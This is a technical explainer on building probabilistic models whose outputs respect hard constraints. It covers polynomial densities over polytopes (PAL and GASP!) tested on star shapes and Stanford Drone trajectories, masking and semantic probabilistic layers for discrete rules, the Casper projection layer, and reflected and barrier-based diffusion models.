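Reusing the integrals helps much more. For 10,000 data points that shared one convex region, GASP! took less than 10 seconds, while estimating the constants by rejection sampling took up to an hour. This test was ten-dimensional according to the paper's text but two-dimensional according to the figure caption, so it is weak evidence about high-dimensional problems.

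### Why exact integration is hard

Weighted model integration means integrating a weight over the region where a logical combination of inequalities holds. Doing this exactly is #P-hard in general, because a method for it could also count the solutions of any logical rule, which is the standard #P-hard problem. A rule over n yes-or-no variables can be turned into a region by giving each variable a coordinate between 0 and 1, where anything above one half means yes. This divides the unit cube into 2^n smaller cubes of equal volume, one for each combination of answers, so the volume of the region where the rule holds, multiplied by 2^n, is the number of combinations that satisfy it.

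This argument uses a constant density, so the difficulty comes entirely from the region. Polynomials add further difficulty. Kurscheidt and colleagues cite a proof that integrating an arbitrary polynomial is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check), even over a single simplex. The problem becomes tractable when the number of dimensions is fixed, and PAL relies on this.

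The next table shows how the amount of computation grows with dimension for polynomials of degree 12. The middle columns follow from standard counting formulas. The last column gives the upper bound that Kurscheidt and colleagues derive for the growth rate of the number of simplices in one convex piece with m inequalities.

| Output dimensions | Terms up to degree 12 | Cubature points per simplex | Growth in simplices |
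|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 84 | m |
| 5 | 6,188 | 924 | m⁹ |
| 10 | 646,646 | 12,376 | m²⁵ |

On a map, doubling the number of inequalities at most roughly doubles the number of simplices in a piece, but in ten dimensions the same doubling raises the upper bound by a factor of about 34 million. A designer can use fewer terms, but this does not reduce the number of simplices. The integration does not depend on the dimension of the input x, so the network can take a long history or a camera image as input without adding computation to the integration.

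### Stars with a known distribution

The star experiment tests whether the layer can learn a distribution cut off by complicated edges. Kurscheidt and colleagues drew stars with 3, 7, 11 and 19 points inside a circle of radius 10. The input is a random location in the star, and the output follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) centred on the input and truncated to the star. They generated 800,000 pairs and used 70% for training. They compared the layer with mixture density networks, which ignore the constraint, and with DeepSeaProbLog using a single Gaussian.

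The table gives average log-likelihoods over ten training runs. The last column, calculated from the truncation identity, shows how much probability a 32-component mixture would have to place in forbidden regions for truncation alone to raise its log-likelihood to that of PAL at degree 14.

| Points of the star | PAL, degree 14 | PAL, degree 18 | Mixture of 8 | Mixture of 32 | DeepSeaProbLog | Leak that would explain the gap |
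|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4.674 | −4.840 | −4.740 | −4.723 | −5.027 | 4.8% |
| 7 | −4.527 | −4.741 | −4.708 | −4.612 | −5.019 | 8.1% |
| 11 | −4.584 | −4.591 | −4.791 | −4.620 | −83.042 | 3.5% |
| 19 | −4.492 | −4.616 | −4.925 | −4.652 | −5.001 | 14.8% |

PAL at degree 14 had the best fit on three of the four stars and was only 0.014 nats behind the degree-10 version on the other. As the star gains points, PAL's lead over the mixture of 8 rises steadily from 0.07 to 0.43 nats, but its lead over the mixture of 32 goes up and down. Kurscheidt and colleagues' observation that the lead widens therefore holds only for the mixture of 8. They give no violation rates for the stars. Bell curves fitted to a narrow star could plausibly put 4 to 15% of their probability outside it, so the mixtures might have matched PAL if they had been truncated after training.

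Raising the degree from 14 to 18 worsened the fit on every star and made the results vary more between runs. In theory, a polynomial of degree 18 can represent everything one of degree 14 can, so the problem was training. DeepSeaProbLog's scores in the table come from the versions with the best held-out log-likelihood. When Kurscheidt and colleagues selected versions by DeepSeaProbLog's own loss, which also rewards satisfying the constraint, its scores fell to between −43 and −206 on three of the stars. On the 11-pointed star, the score rose from −83 to −43, still far below every other model's.

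### Two campus scenes

For real data, Kurscheidt and colleagues used two scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of aerial recordings. According to Stanford, the recordings show pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders, cars, buses and golf carts on a university campus. The researchers drew the non-walkable areas by hand as polygons. The larger scene had 415 trajectories after they removed stationary and very short ones, and the smaller had 119 before this removal. They assigned whole trajectories to training, validation or test, so no test trajectory appears in the training data.

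The data meet the condition for the truncation identity. According to the dataset's documentation on PyPI, *Constrained Stanford Drone Dataset*, every trajectory satisfies the constraints. The annotators selected trajectories that follow the roads, and where one slightly touched a building, they moved it outwards. The test therefore shows how well the models predict road users who stay out of forbidden areas, but not how well they would predict someone who cuts across one.

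In the simpler task, each model learned a single distribution of positions, with no input. PAL used splines, and its competitors were Gaussian mixtures and neural spline flows. The next table shows the version of each model with the best log-likelihood. Kurscheidt and colleagues did not test truncated competitors, so the figures after truncation come from applying the identity to their published results.

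| Model | Larger scene: violation | Log-likelihood | After truncation | Smaller scene: violation | Log-likelihood | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, 16 knots, 10 components | 0 | −2.937 | −2.937 | 0 | −3.301 | −3.301 |
| Mixture of 100 Gaussians | 1.19% | −2.917 | −2.905 | 0.66% | −3.259 | −3.252 |
| Neural spline flow | 1.50% | −2.919 | −2.904 | 0.71% | −3.266 | −3.259 |

The leaks of about 0.6 to 1.2% attributed earlier to flows are from the mixtures of 100 Gaussians. The flows leaked 0.7 to 5.7% across all sizes. Larger mixtures leaked less because they can use narrower components near the walls. Mixtures of 5 Gaussians leaked over 12% in both scenes.

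Kurscheidt and colleagues conclude that PAL guarantees the constraint without compromising accuracy, which is nearly right for these data. A truncated mixture would score 0.03 nats higher than PAL in the larger scene and 0.05 higher in the smaller one. The constraint cannot cause this loss, since truncation only improves the fit. The splines fit these data slightly worse than bell curves do. In the larger scene, PAL's log-likelihood rose from −3.013 with 8 knots to −2.937 with 16, the most tested, so more knots might close the gap.

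PAL's largest version had only 650 parameters, about as many as the mixture of 100 components, whereas the best flow in the larger scene had 228,300. Integrating the largest polynomial over one of the hand-drawn maps took 17 seconds on a single graphics card.

### Predicting where someone will go

The harder task is to predict future positions. A network reads five positions from a trajectory, spaced 70 recorded steps (about 2.3 seconds) apart, and outputs a density for where the person or vehicle will be at some later moment. Half of the target positions come from the next 70 steps and half from the whole remaining trajectory. The correct density can therefore have several peaks, for example one along each street that leaves a junction.

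This comparison has no flow, because a network that outputs all of a flow's parameters would have needed millions of weights in its last layer alone. The table again shows the version of each model with the best log-likelihood, except that DeepSeaProbLog's is the best of the versions its own loss selected. The paper's main text swaps PAL's results for 10 and 14 knots, so the figures here follow its appendix.

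| Model | Larger scene: violation | Log-likelihood | After truncation, at least | Smaller scene: violation | Log-likelihood | After truncation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 0 | −2.086 | −2.086 | 0 | −2.091 | −2.091 |
| Mixture of 50 Gaussians | 20.99% | −2.644 | −2.41 | 15.61% | −2.396 | −2.23 |
| DeepSeaProbLog, one Gaussian | 49.05% | −3.876 | −3.20 | 35.99% | −3.611 | −3.17 |

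The mixture networks put much more probability in forbidden areas than they did in the first task. Kurscheidt and colleagues attribute this to having less data, since the network has to learn a separate density for every possible past. In one of their examples, the mixture predicts a path straight through a forbidden area, while PAL's density bends around it. Some mixture networks failed almost completely, and one configuration had an average violation rate of 83%. PAL's training was not perfectly stable either. In the larger scene, the scores of one PAL configuration averaged −2.942 and varied widely between runs.

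### How much of the lead comes from truncation

In the larger scene, PAL leads the best mixture by 0.56 nats. The truncation identity can split this lead into the part that truncating the mixture afterwards would recover and the part that would remain.

The mixture's leak e differs between inputs, so the gain from truncation is the average of −ln(1 − e) over all inputs. Because this function curves upwards, its average is at least its value at the average leak, −ln(1 − 0.2099) = 0.236. Truncation would therefore raise the mixture from −2.644 to at least −2.41.

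The gain also has an upper limit if the leak on each input is capped. Kurscheidt and colleagues report leaks of up to 70% on certain trajectories. If no input exceeds this and the average leak is 21%, the gain is largest when 30% of the inputs leak 70% and the rest leak nothing, which gives 0.30 · 1.204 = 0.36 nats. The truncated mixture would then score between −2.41 and −2.28, and PAL would still lead by 0.20 to 0.32 nats, so truncation accounts for roughly half of PAL's original lead.

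In the smaller scene, the same calculation reduces the lead from 0.31 nats to between 0.04 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is about 0.08 nats there and 0.09 in the larger scene. The remaining lead could therefore be chance in the smaller scene but probably is not in the larger one. These standard errors measure only variation between training runs. All runs used the same test trajectories, at most about 62 in the larger scene and 18 in the smaller, and results on other trajectories could differ by more.

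The remaining lead could come from training under the constraint, which improved the result by 0.09 nats in the half-normal example. PAL's splines do not seem to describe the data better in general, since they did slightly worse than mixtures in the task without inputs. Other differences in training could also explain the lead, since PAL used a different optimiser and Kurscheidt and colleagues report that mixtures overfitted in some settings. Training the same splines without the constraint, truncating them afterwards and comparing them with PAL would isolate the effect of training under the constraint.

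A designer who only needs allowed samples may not need PAL on a map like this. They could draw from the best mixture and discard the forbidden samples, which would take about 1.3 draws on average for each accepted one, assuming a typical leak of 21%.

PAL's exact integrals are more useful when a system needs reliable probabilities. If a new obstacle appears, GASP! can compute how likely the person is to enter its area by integrating the density over the part of the allowed region that the obstacle covers and dividing by the old normalising constant. A sampling estimate of this probability becomes inaccurate when the obstacle is small, because few samples land on it. GASP! can also integrate out one coordinate to get the exact distribution of the other.

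### Positions, paths and changing maps

PAL's guarantee covers a single predicted position, not the path taken to reach it. Two predicted positions on opposite sides of a building are both allowed, even though the straight line between them runs through the building. A system that samples a position for each of several moments and connects them can therefore still produce a forbidden path.

Predicting a whole path at once would require a density with two dimensions for each moment, or 24 dimensions for 12 moments. A general polynomial of degree 12 in 24 dimensions has about 1.25 billion terms. The constraint would also apply only at those 12 moments unless it covered the lines between them. All experiments with a trained PAL use two output dimensions.

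Its edges also have to be straight. If the map contains a round fountain, the polygon that represents it has to enclose the whole circle to keep the guarantee. An octagon around the circle covers 5.5% more area than the fountain, and a polygon with 16 sides covers 1.3% more. One real pedestrian walking through the extra strip makes the model's log-likelihood minus infinity. More sides make the strip thinner but add inequalities and simplices. Kurscheidt and colleagues plan to extend PAL to non-linear constraints. According to *Foundations of MT-PDCL* (2026), which proposes a logic for continuous probabilities, exact integration for non-linear arithmetic already exists. PAL would need a version fast enough for training.

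When the map changes, the guarantee holds without retraining the network, because the factor 1[y in C] can use the new map immediately, although the fit may suffer. But the normalising constant will be wrong until GASP! has recomputed the integrals. A delay of 17 seconds is fine for a new building and probably acceptable for a van that parks during the day, but it is far too slow for moving cars, whose positions change many times a second. Simplifying the obstacles would not help much, since even a single triangle took 10 seconds at degree 12.

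Other designs avoid the integral. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) uses an optimisation layer to handle linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". It replaces the constraint set with its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, and proves that the outputs still satisfy the original constraints exactly. An optimisation layer returns a solution but does not by itself provide a density or a likelihood.

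For simple regions, a suitable formula for the network's outputs can be enough to keep them inside the region. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists several such formulas. To keep a list of numbers in increasing order, for example, a network can output the lowest number and the non-negative steps between successive numbers. To produce shares that add up to one, it can output non-negative weights and divide each by their sum. If the formula is smooth and invertible, the density follows from the change-of-variables rule that normalising flows use, so the model needs no integral over the region. A robot's joint limits have this simple form, since each joint only has to stay between two angles. The space around the buildings on a campus does not have such a simple form.

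## Logical rules over discrete outputs: masks and semantic probabilistic layers

If a model chooses from a finite list, its normalising constant is a sum instead of an integral, and truncation becomes easy for an allowed region of any shape. The network gives each entry k a score f_k, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To enforce a constraint, the designer adds a mask r_k, which is 1 for allowed entries and 0 for forbidden ones:

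p_k = r_k · exp(f_k) / Σ r_i · exp(f_i).

If three entries have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is forbidden, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The truncation identity holds here too, so the log-likelihood rises by −ln(1 − 0.5), or 0.693 nats. The method requires only that every input has at least one allowed entry.

### Grids and candidate paths

A designer can turn a map into a list by dividing it into grid cells. Heatmap forecasters such as HOME (2021) output a probability for each cell. To get a continuous position, the designer can spread a cell's probability evenly over the allowed part of the cell, which keeps the guarantee even when a wall cuts through the cell.

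Coarse cells blur the density, but the loss of fit can be small. In the half-normal example, cells of width 1 score −0.766 nats and cells of width 0.5 score −0.736, against a best possible score of −0.726. Both beat the Gaussian truncated after training, which scored −0.815. The larger problem is the number of cells. A square 100 metres on a side has 40,000 cells at a resolution of half a metre and a million at 10 centimetres, and a forecaster needs such a grid for every future moment. Separate grids also don't specify how the cell occupied at one moment is related to the cell occupied at the next, so they do not define a distribution over paths.

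*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) instead used a list of whole trajectories for a car. The list was a small subset of 20,000 recorded trajectories, chosen so that every recorded trajectory stays within a set distance of some member at every moment. Finding the smallest such subset is NP-hard, so the paper used a greedy method that repeatedly adds the trajectory that covers the most uncovered ones. Fewer than 2,000 trajectories were enough to cover six seconds of driving to within 2 metres. Another version generated the candidates from a model of how a car steers and accelerates, starting from the car's current speed. Every candidate is then physically possible, and impossible movements have probability zero because they are not on the list.

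Phan-Minh and colleagues relied on CoverNet learning to give low probability to candidates that leave the road, and did not mask them. Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020), in *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, computed which candidates stay entirely within the drivable area, which is exactly the mask r_k, but used it in a training penalty. The penalty kept more predictions on the road at every amount of training data they tried, but did not eliminate violations. It also let them pretrain the network on maps alone, which helped considerably when recorded trajectories were scarce. A designer could use the same list of candidates for the penalty in pretraining and the mask in the final model.

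PAL's guarantee applies to single positions, so a path can still cross a building between two of them. With a mask over 2,000 candidate paths, a program can check the line between every pair of consecutive positions and remove any path that crosses a building.

A discrete set of candidates has limited resolution. An error of 2 metres is about the width of a car, so a real car may stay on the road while its nearest candidate crosses the kerb. If the mask removes that candidate, the designer has to relabel the training example with the nearest allowed candidate to avoid an infinite loss.

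Some forecasters reduce the error by having the network add a correction to the chosen candidate. Boulton and colleagues found that the corrections shrank as the list of candidates grew. The average fell from 0.70 metres with 16 candidates to 0.18 metres with 1,571, and the largest fell from 63.67 metres to 2.93 metres. Even a small correction can push an allowed path off the road, so a model that adds one after masking no longer guarantees zero probability for forbidden paths.

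### Masking one step at a time

Many rules apply to several choices together, and the combinations quickly become too numerous to mask individually. Forty yes-or-no choices have more than a trillion combinations. A common shortcut is to make the choices one after another and, at each step, mask the values that cannot lead to an allowed result. This gives forbidden combinations probability zero, but it generally does not produce the truncated distribution over the allowed ones.

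Suppose a model first chooses A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and then chooses u with probability 0.01 or v with probability 0.99. The rule allows only u after A, but either u or v after B. Both first choices can still lead to an allowed result, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. After A, it removes v and raises the probability of u from 0.01 to 1. The final result therefore starts with A 90% of the time.

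Exact conditioning weighs each first choice by the probability that an allowed continuation follows:

- A: 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009
- B: 0.1 · 1 = 0.1

Dividing by the total, 0.109, gives A a probability of about 0.083 and B about 0.917. The unmasked model rarely produces an allowed result that starts with A, but stepwise masking makes such results the most common.

Exact conditioning divides the probability of every allowed combination by the same number, 1 − e. Stepwise masking instead divides it by the total probability of the allowed options at each step, multiplied across all steps. This product is 0.01 for a result that starts with A and 1 for a result that starts with B. Stepwise masking therefore favours combinations that pass through steps where the mask removes most of the probability.

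If the real data follow the exact conditional, the unmasked model's log-likelihood for the first choice together with an allowed continuation is −2.501 nats. Stepwise masking raises it to −2.121, and exact conditioning to −0.285. The distortion comes from adding masks to a model trained without them. If the model is trained with the masks, it can learn through maximum likelihood to give A a probability of 0.083 at the first step.

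Language models have this problem when they must produce valid code or another fixed format. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program can mask every token the grammar forbids. Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim to sample from the exact conditional distribution instead.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

Exact conditioning requires the total probability of all allowed combinations. For yes-or-no outputs, *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* gives a way to compute this total without listing them. The layer's distribution is

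p(y | x) = q(y; f(x)) · c(x, y) / Z(x),

where f(x) is the network's summary of the input, q is a distribution over the outputs, c is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if not, and Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all outputs. PAL has the same form, with an integral in place of the sum.

Both q and c are circuits like the one that computes the semantic loss, and each of their inputs concerns a single variable. Take the rule that anything labelled "cat" or "dog" must also be labelled "animal". Five of the eight combinations satisfy it, and one circuit for it is

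[animal] · ([cat] + [not cat]) · ([dog] + [not dog]) + [not animal] · [not cat] · [not dog],

where each bracket is 1 if its label has the stated value and 0 otherwise. The first product covers the four combinations with an animal and the second covers the one without.

Suppose the network gives independent probabilities of 0.5 for animal, 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Replacing each bracket with its probability gives

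Z = 0.5 · (0.6 + 0.4) · (0.3 + 0.7) + 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.64.

One pass through the circuit therefore adds up the probabilities of all five allowed combinations, which total 0.64. After normalisation, the probability of "animal" rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.78, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and the probability of a cat that is not an animal is zero. The semantic loss uses the same total, but it only adds −ln 0.64 to the training loss and does not change the output.

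This shortcut works because the circuits have certain properties:

- Decomposability: the factors of each product involve different variables. A sum over all combinations can then be split into separate sums, one for each factor.
- Smoothness: the terms of each addition involve the same variables, so every term covers the same set of combinations.
- Determinism: for any one combination, at most one term of an addition is non-zero. This prevents the rule's circuit from counting a combination twice.
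- Compatibility: the two circuits divide the variables in the same way, so their product is again a decomposable circuit.

If the circuits for q and c are smooth, decomposable and compatible, computing Z takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. If both circuits are also deterministic, finding the most probable allowed output takes no longer. Otherwise, the layer approximates that output.

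A simple choice for q is a mixture of models that each treat the outputs as independent. This mixture is compatible with every smooth and decomposable circuit. The network outputs the mixture weights and the probabilities for each label, so the mixture can represent that some labels tend to occur together even when no rule links them. Because Z is exact and differentiable, ordinary maximum likelihood can train the whole model.

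A version with only one circuit keeps the compiled rule and gives each addition learned weights that sum to one, so the output is normalised automatically. In the animal example, the network could put a weight of 0.8 on the first product and 0.2 on the second, with further weights for cat and dog. To sample from the circuit, a program starts at the last addition, picks a term according to the weights, and continues inside that term. It never reaches a dead end, because every complete choice satisfies the rule. If the compiled rule has too few weights for a complicated distribution, a designer can mix several copies of the circuit without adding any forbidden outputs.

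Neither version works for positions on a map. Kurscheidt and colleagues point out that linear inequalities over continuous variables have no equivalent circuit with the required properties, so PAL uses polynomials.

### How large the circuit becomes

The circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule. This reflects the same #P-hardness that limits exact integration, since setting every bracket to 1 makes the circuit count the rule's solutions. Practical rules often compile to small circuits because the same sub-problem occurs many times and the circuit can store its answer once.

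A 12-by-12 grid has about 1.8 × 10²⁹ routes between opposite corners that move only along rows and columns and never visit a square twice. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* reports a circuit size of 10¹⁰ for its 12-by-12 route task. This is much smaller than the number of routes but still far too large for a network to output a separate weight for every connection, so the experiment used the version with two circuits.

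The circuit's size also depends on the order in which the compiler considers the variables, because that order determines which sub-problems are the same. A designer therefore cannot tell from the length of a rule whether its circuit will fit in memory. In practice, the designer finds out by compiling the rule, which only has to be done once if the rule is fixed.

### Routes, rankings and label hierarchies

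The layer's main experiments repeat the grid-path and sushi tasks on which Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss, and add a harder one. There, a network is given an image of a map from the computer game Warcraft II and has to predict the route between opposite corners with the lowest total weight, where water and mountains have higher weights than open land. The table gives the percentage of outputs that satisfy the rule and the percentage that are entirely correct.

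| Method | Grid paths: valid | Correct | Sushi rankings: valid | Correct | Warcraft routes: valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | 7.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 56.9 | 55.0 |
| Semantic loss | 75.2 | 28.5 | 69.8 | 15.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Semantic loss with an entropy term | 91.6 | 30.1 | 96.0 | 18.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100 | 37.6 | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 78.2 |

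The entropy term rewards the network for concentrating its probability on fewer outputs. It removes most of the invalid paths and rankings but adds only two or three points of accuracy. On the Warcraft maps, almost every valid route predicted with the semantic loss was also correct, so nearly all the errors were invalid routes. The layer replaced these with valid routes, many of which were correct.

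It did worse on one measure, the percentage of individual labels that were correct, which fell from 97.7 to 96.3 on the Warcraft maps. But a correct route with one piece missing is useless and has only one wrong label, while a route that goes the wrong way round a lake has many. The per-label score is therefore a poor measure of how well a method handles rules of this kind.

The experiments on label hierarchies compare the layer with HMCNN rather than with the semantic loss. HMCNN is a network that adjusts its scores so that it never predicts a subclass without its parent. Both methods always satisfy the hierarchy, so any difference in accuracy must have another cause. The twelve datasets cover gene functions, medical images, microscopic algae and emails, with between 56 and 4,130 classes. The layer predicted the full set of labels correctly more often than HMCNN on eleven datasets and about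 equally often on the twelfth. The gain was largest for the algae, where the rate rose from 48.2% to 58.7%, but on most of the gene datasets both methods were right less than 7% of the time. The layer probably does better because it can learn which labels occur together, while HMCNN predicts them separately apart from enforcing the hierarchy.

### Casper: correcting the answer instead of the distribution

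Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, gave up the exact total to handle larger problems. Their layer, Casper, takes a separate distribution for each output variable and changes these distributions so that their most probable values together satisfy the rule.

With one variable, Casper makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that gives an allowed value the highest probability. Suppose a network assigns a shape's colour probabilities of 0.3 for yellow, 0.5 for red and 0.2 for blue, and the rule says that the shape is yellow. Casper averages the probabilities of yellow and red and leaves a small gap ε between them. With ε = 0.01, the result is 0.405 for yellow, 0.395 for red and 0.2 for blue. For speed, the layer uses a formula that sometimes changes more values than necessary, but Konathala and colleagues prove that it selects the same value as the exact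 projection. Both select the allowed value with the highest original probability.

With several variables, Casper handles them in an order that the user sets. A compilation step first ensures that an early choice cannot leave a later variable without any allowed value. This step starts with the last variable and looks for combinations of rules that would exclude all its values. For example, if one rule required yellow shapes to be circles and another required them to be squares, it would add the rule that no shape is yellow. It repeats this for each earlier variable, ending with the first. When the layer runs, it looks up which values are still allowed for each variable in turn and fixes the variable. It can handle variables at the same time if no rule connects them.

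Compilation can still take exponential time. The bound is proportional to (r + n) · k^(w+1), where r is the number of rules, n is the number of variables, k is the maximum number of values per variable, and w is the largest number of earlier variables that any variable depends on, including dependencies that compilation adds. With ten values per variable, raising w from 1 to 10 raises k^(w+1) from 100 to 10¹¹. Casper therefore scales well when a designer can write the rule so that each variable depends on few others.

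Konathala and colleagues did this for the Warcraft maps. Their variables are the squares occupied at successive steps, and each square only has to be next to the previous one. The resulting walk may visit a square twice, so a program removes the loops afterwards. The table shows the percentage of routes that are valid and the percentage that have the lowest possible cost.

| Method | 12 × 12: valid | Lowest cost | 30 × 30: valid | Lowest cost |
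|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Casper, added after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| Casper, in training and use | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

CCN+ is another layer with a guarantee, and CTSketch is an approximate method without one. On the larger grid, Casper always produced a valid route, but only about one in eight was optimal, and about 40% were within 10% of optimal. Most of Casper's benefit came from enforcing the rule at the end. Training with the layer added only 0.4 to 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. A designer can therefore attach Casper to an existing network and expect nearly the same result.

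Semantic probabilistic layers timed out even on the smaller grid, where the limit was five seconds per training example. This is consistent with their earlier results on 12-by-12 maps, because the comparison used the new step-by-step version of the rule and compiled it with one variable for every possible move. The timeout reflects this general-purpose compilation more than the difficulty of exact normalisation. If the unscaled probability of a walk is a product of terms for single moves, a program can normalise exactly by summing over all allowed walks, keeping one running total per square and updating it at each of the 143 steps. On the smaller grid, this takes fewer than 100,000 multiplications.

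Casper is fast for a layer with a guarantee. On the smaller grid, one pass through the 10,000 training maps took Casper 11.8 seconds, compared with 202.8 for CCN+ and 2.0 for CTSketch. On the larger grid, Casper took 80.8 seconds. In another test, the task was to add up to 1,024 handwritten digits. With 1,024 digits, Casper took about as long as CTSketch, but both gave the right total only about 2% of the time. Casper's guarantee is also less distinctive on this task, because CTSketch adds the digits it reads with ordinary arithmetic, so its total always matches them.

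For Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, a neural solver with Casper added gave the correct board 66.0% of the time, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch. Much of this lead disappeared when the full system blanked out doubtful cells and used a conventional logic program to fill them in, which gave 84.7% with Casper and 81.0% with CTSketch.

### What Casper loses

In the colour example, the forbidden colours still have a total probability of 0.595 after the correction. A program that takes the most probable colour always obeys the rule, but one that samples from the distribution breaks it about 60% of the time. Casper therefore does not impose a hard constraint on the probability of violation. It also does not give a normalised probability for a complete allowed combination, so a planner cannot use it to compare allowed routes.

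Casper also may not choose the most probable allowed combination. In the example with A and B, it would choose A first because A has probability 0.9, and would then have to choose u. The network gives A followed by u probability 0.009. B followed by v is also allowed and has probability 0.099, eleven times as much. If the user put the second variable first, Casper would choose v and then B, so the answer depends on the order of the variables.

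To get a real distribution, a designer can keep Casper's compilation step and replace the projection with a mask. At every step, the compiled rules determine which values can still lead to an allowed result. Setting the probabilities of the other values to zero and rescaling the rest produces a distribution that gives forbidden combinations zero probability and whose likelihood is easy to compute. If the network was trained without the masks, the result has the same distortion as stepwise masking, which turned 0.083 into 0.9 in the example. Training with the masks applied can reduce this distortion if the network can condition each choice on the earlier ones.

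## Diffusion processes confined to the allowed region

Masking a model one step at a time distorts its distribution unless the model trains with the same masks. Diffusion models have a similar problem with continuous outputs. Lou and Ermon (2023), in *Reflected Diffusion Models*, note that many image generators clip every pixel to its valid range after each denoising step but train with noise that has no such limit. The generating process therefore doesn't match the process that the network learned to reverse. The remedy is to confine the noise to the valid range during training too. Such a model doesn't need the normalising constant that restricts PAL to a few dimensions, but it does need some information about the boundary.

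### Reflecting the noise

An ordinary diffusion model adds noise by following the equation

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dB,

where f is a steady drift, g sets the strength of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. In a bounded region, Brownian motion sooner or later crosses the boundary with probability one. Reflected diffusion adds a boundary term:

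dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dB + dL.

L stays constant while x is inside C. When x reaches the boundary, L pushes it inward at right angles to the boundary, just enough to keep it in C. Without drift, the noise spreads probability through C, as heat spreads through a sealed container, until the distribution is uniform. *Reflected diffusion models adapt to low-dimensional data* (2026) lists this simple final distribution among the practical advantages of working on a cube.

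To generate a sample, the model starts at a uniformly random point of C and runs the process backwards. The reversed process also reflects at the boundary. Its drift contains the score ∇ ln p_t(x), where p_t is the density of the data after reflected noise has acted for a time t. One step of length h is

x_new = refl(x + [g² · s(x, t) − f] · h + g · √h · z),

where s is the network's estimate of the score, z is a standard normal draw, and refl folds any part of the step beyond a wall back into C. On the interval from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 from 0.9 would end at 1.15, so refl returns 0.85. Clipping would return 1. The two rules lead to the same process as the steps become infinitely small, but Lou and Ermon got better samples with reflection.

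For polygons and other shapes, Fishman, Klarner and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains*, follow each step in a straight line until it hits a wall. They then replace its direction d with d − 2(d·n)n, where n is the wall's unit normal, and continue for the remaining length, reflecting again at each further wall it hits.

### Learning the score near a wall

Ordinary diffusion training takes little compute because the density of a noisy point, given the data point it came from, is a Gaussian. With reflection, the noisy point may have arrived directly or after bouncing, so its density is a sum of Gaussian values, one for the point itself and one for each of its mirror images. For a data point at 0.9, a boundary at 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at 0.95 is 1.93 for the direct route plus 1.51 for the mirror image at 1.05. The total is 3.44,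 since the other images add almost nothing.

When the noise is heavy, many mirror images contribute to the sum, so Lou and Ermon switch to a sum of cosine waves. With both formulas available, about five terms are enough at any noise level. On a cube, each coordinate reflects independently, so a program can treat the coordinates one at a time. Training therefore takes about as long as for an ordinary diffusion model.

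On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the 2023 reflected diffusion model achieved a respectable FID of 2.72. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better; the best ordinary model in the comparison scored 1.97. Reflection helped more when steering the generator towards a requested class. Without clipping, mild steering made about half of an ordinary model's samples diverge, and strong steering with clipping oversaturated the colours. The reflected model avoided both problems, although the colours were judged by eye.

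Most other regions have no such formula for the density. An alternative loss needs only noisy samples, which a program can get by simulating the reflected noise. It averages ½|s|² + div s, where div s is the sum of the derivatives of each component of s along its own axis. On a bounded region, however, the correct loss also contains an integral over the boundary of p · (s·n), and researchers disagree about how to handle it:

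- Lou and Ermon consider the integral intractable and avoid this loss.
- Fishman and colleagues multiply the network's output by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so the integral vanishes. The true score has no component across the wall but can have one along it, and the factor suppresses that component too.
- Nordenhög and Sharma (2025), in *Score-based constrained generative modeling via Langevin diffusions with boundary conditions*, estimate the integral from how far simulated steps overshoot the wall before they are folded back. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size if the boundary is smooth, which excludes the corners of a polygon.

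### Moving the boundary infinitely far away

Fishman and colleagues' other construction leaves out the reflection and changes how the model measures distance. For a convex polytope defined by inequalities aᵢ·x < bᵢ, with each aᵢ of length one, the logarithmic barrier is

φ(x) = −Σ ln(bᵢ − aᵢ·x).

Each bracket is the distance from x to one wall, so φ grows without limit as x approaches any wall. The method measures lengths with the matrix G(x) of φ's second derivatives. For a single wall at zero, φ is −ln x and G is 1/x², so a small step dx has length dx/x. The distance from 1 to a point ε in front of the wall is ln(1/ε). Halving ε adds 0.693 to this distance, so the wall is infinitely far away.

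The noising process in this geometry is

dx = ½ div(G⁻¹) dt + G^(−1/2) dB.

For the single wall this becomes dx = x dt + x dB. The noise is proportional to the distance from the wall and dies away before x can reach it. In a bounded polytope, this process also converges to the uniform distribution. One step of the reversed process is

x_new = proj([x + (½ div(G⁻¹) + G⁻¹s) · h + √h · G^(−1/2) · z]),

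where proj moves a point outside C back into it. An exact step would follow the shortest paths of the new geometry, but Fishman and colleagues have no formula for these and approximate them with a straight step and a correction. The correction matters because a finite step keeps the noise strength of its starting point. In the single-wall noising process, an uncorrected step with h = 0.25 would cross the wall with probability 0.6%.

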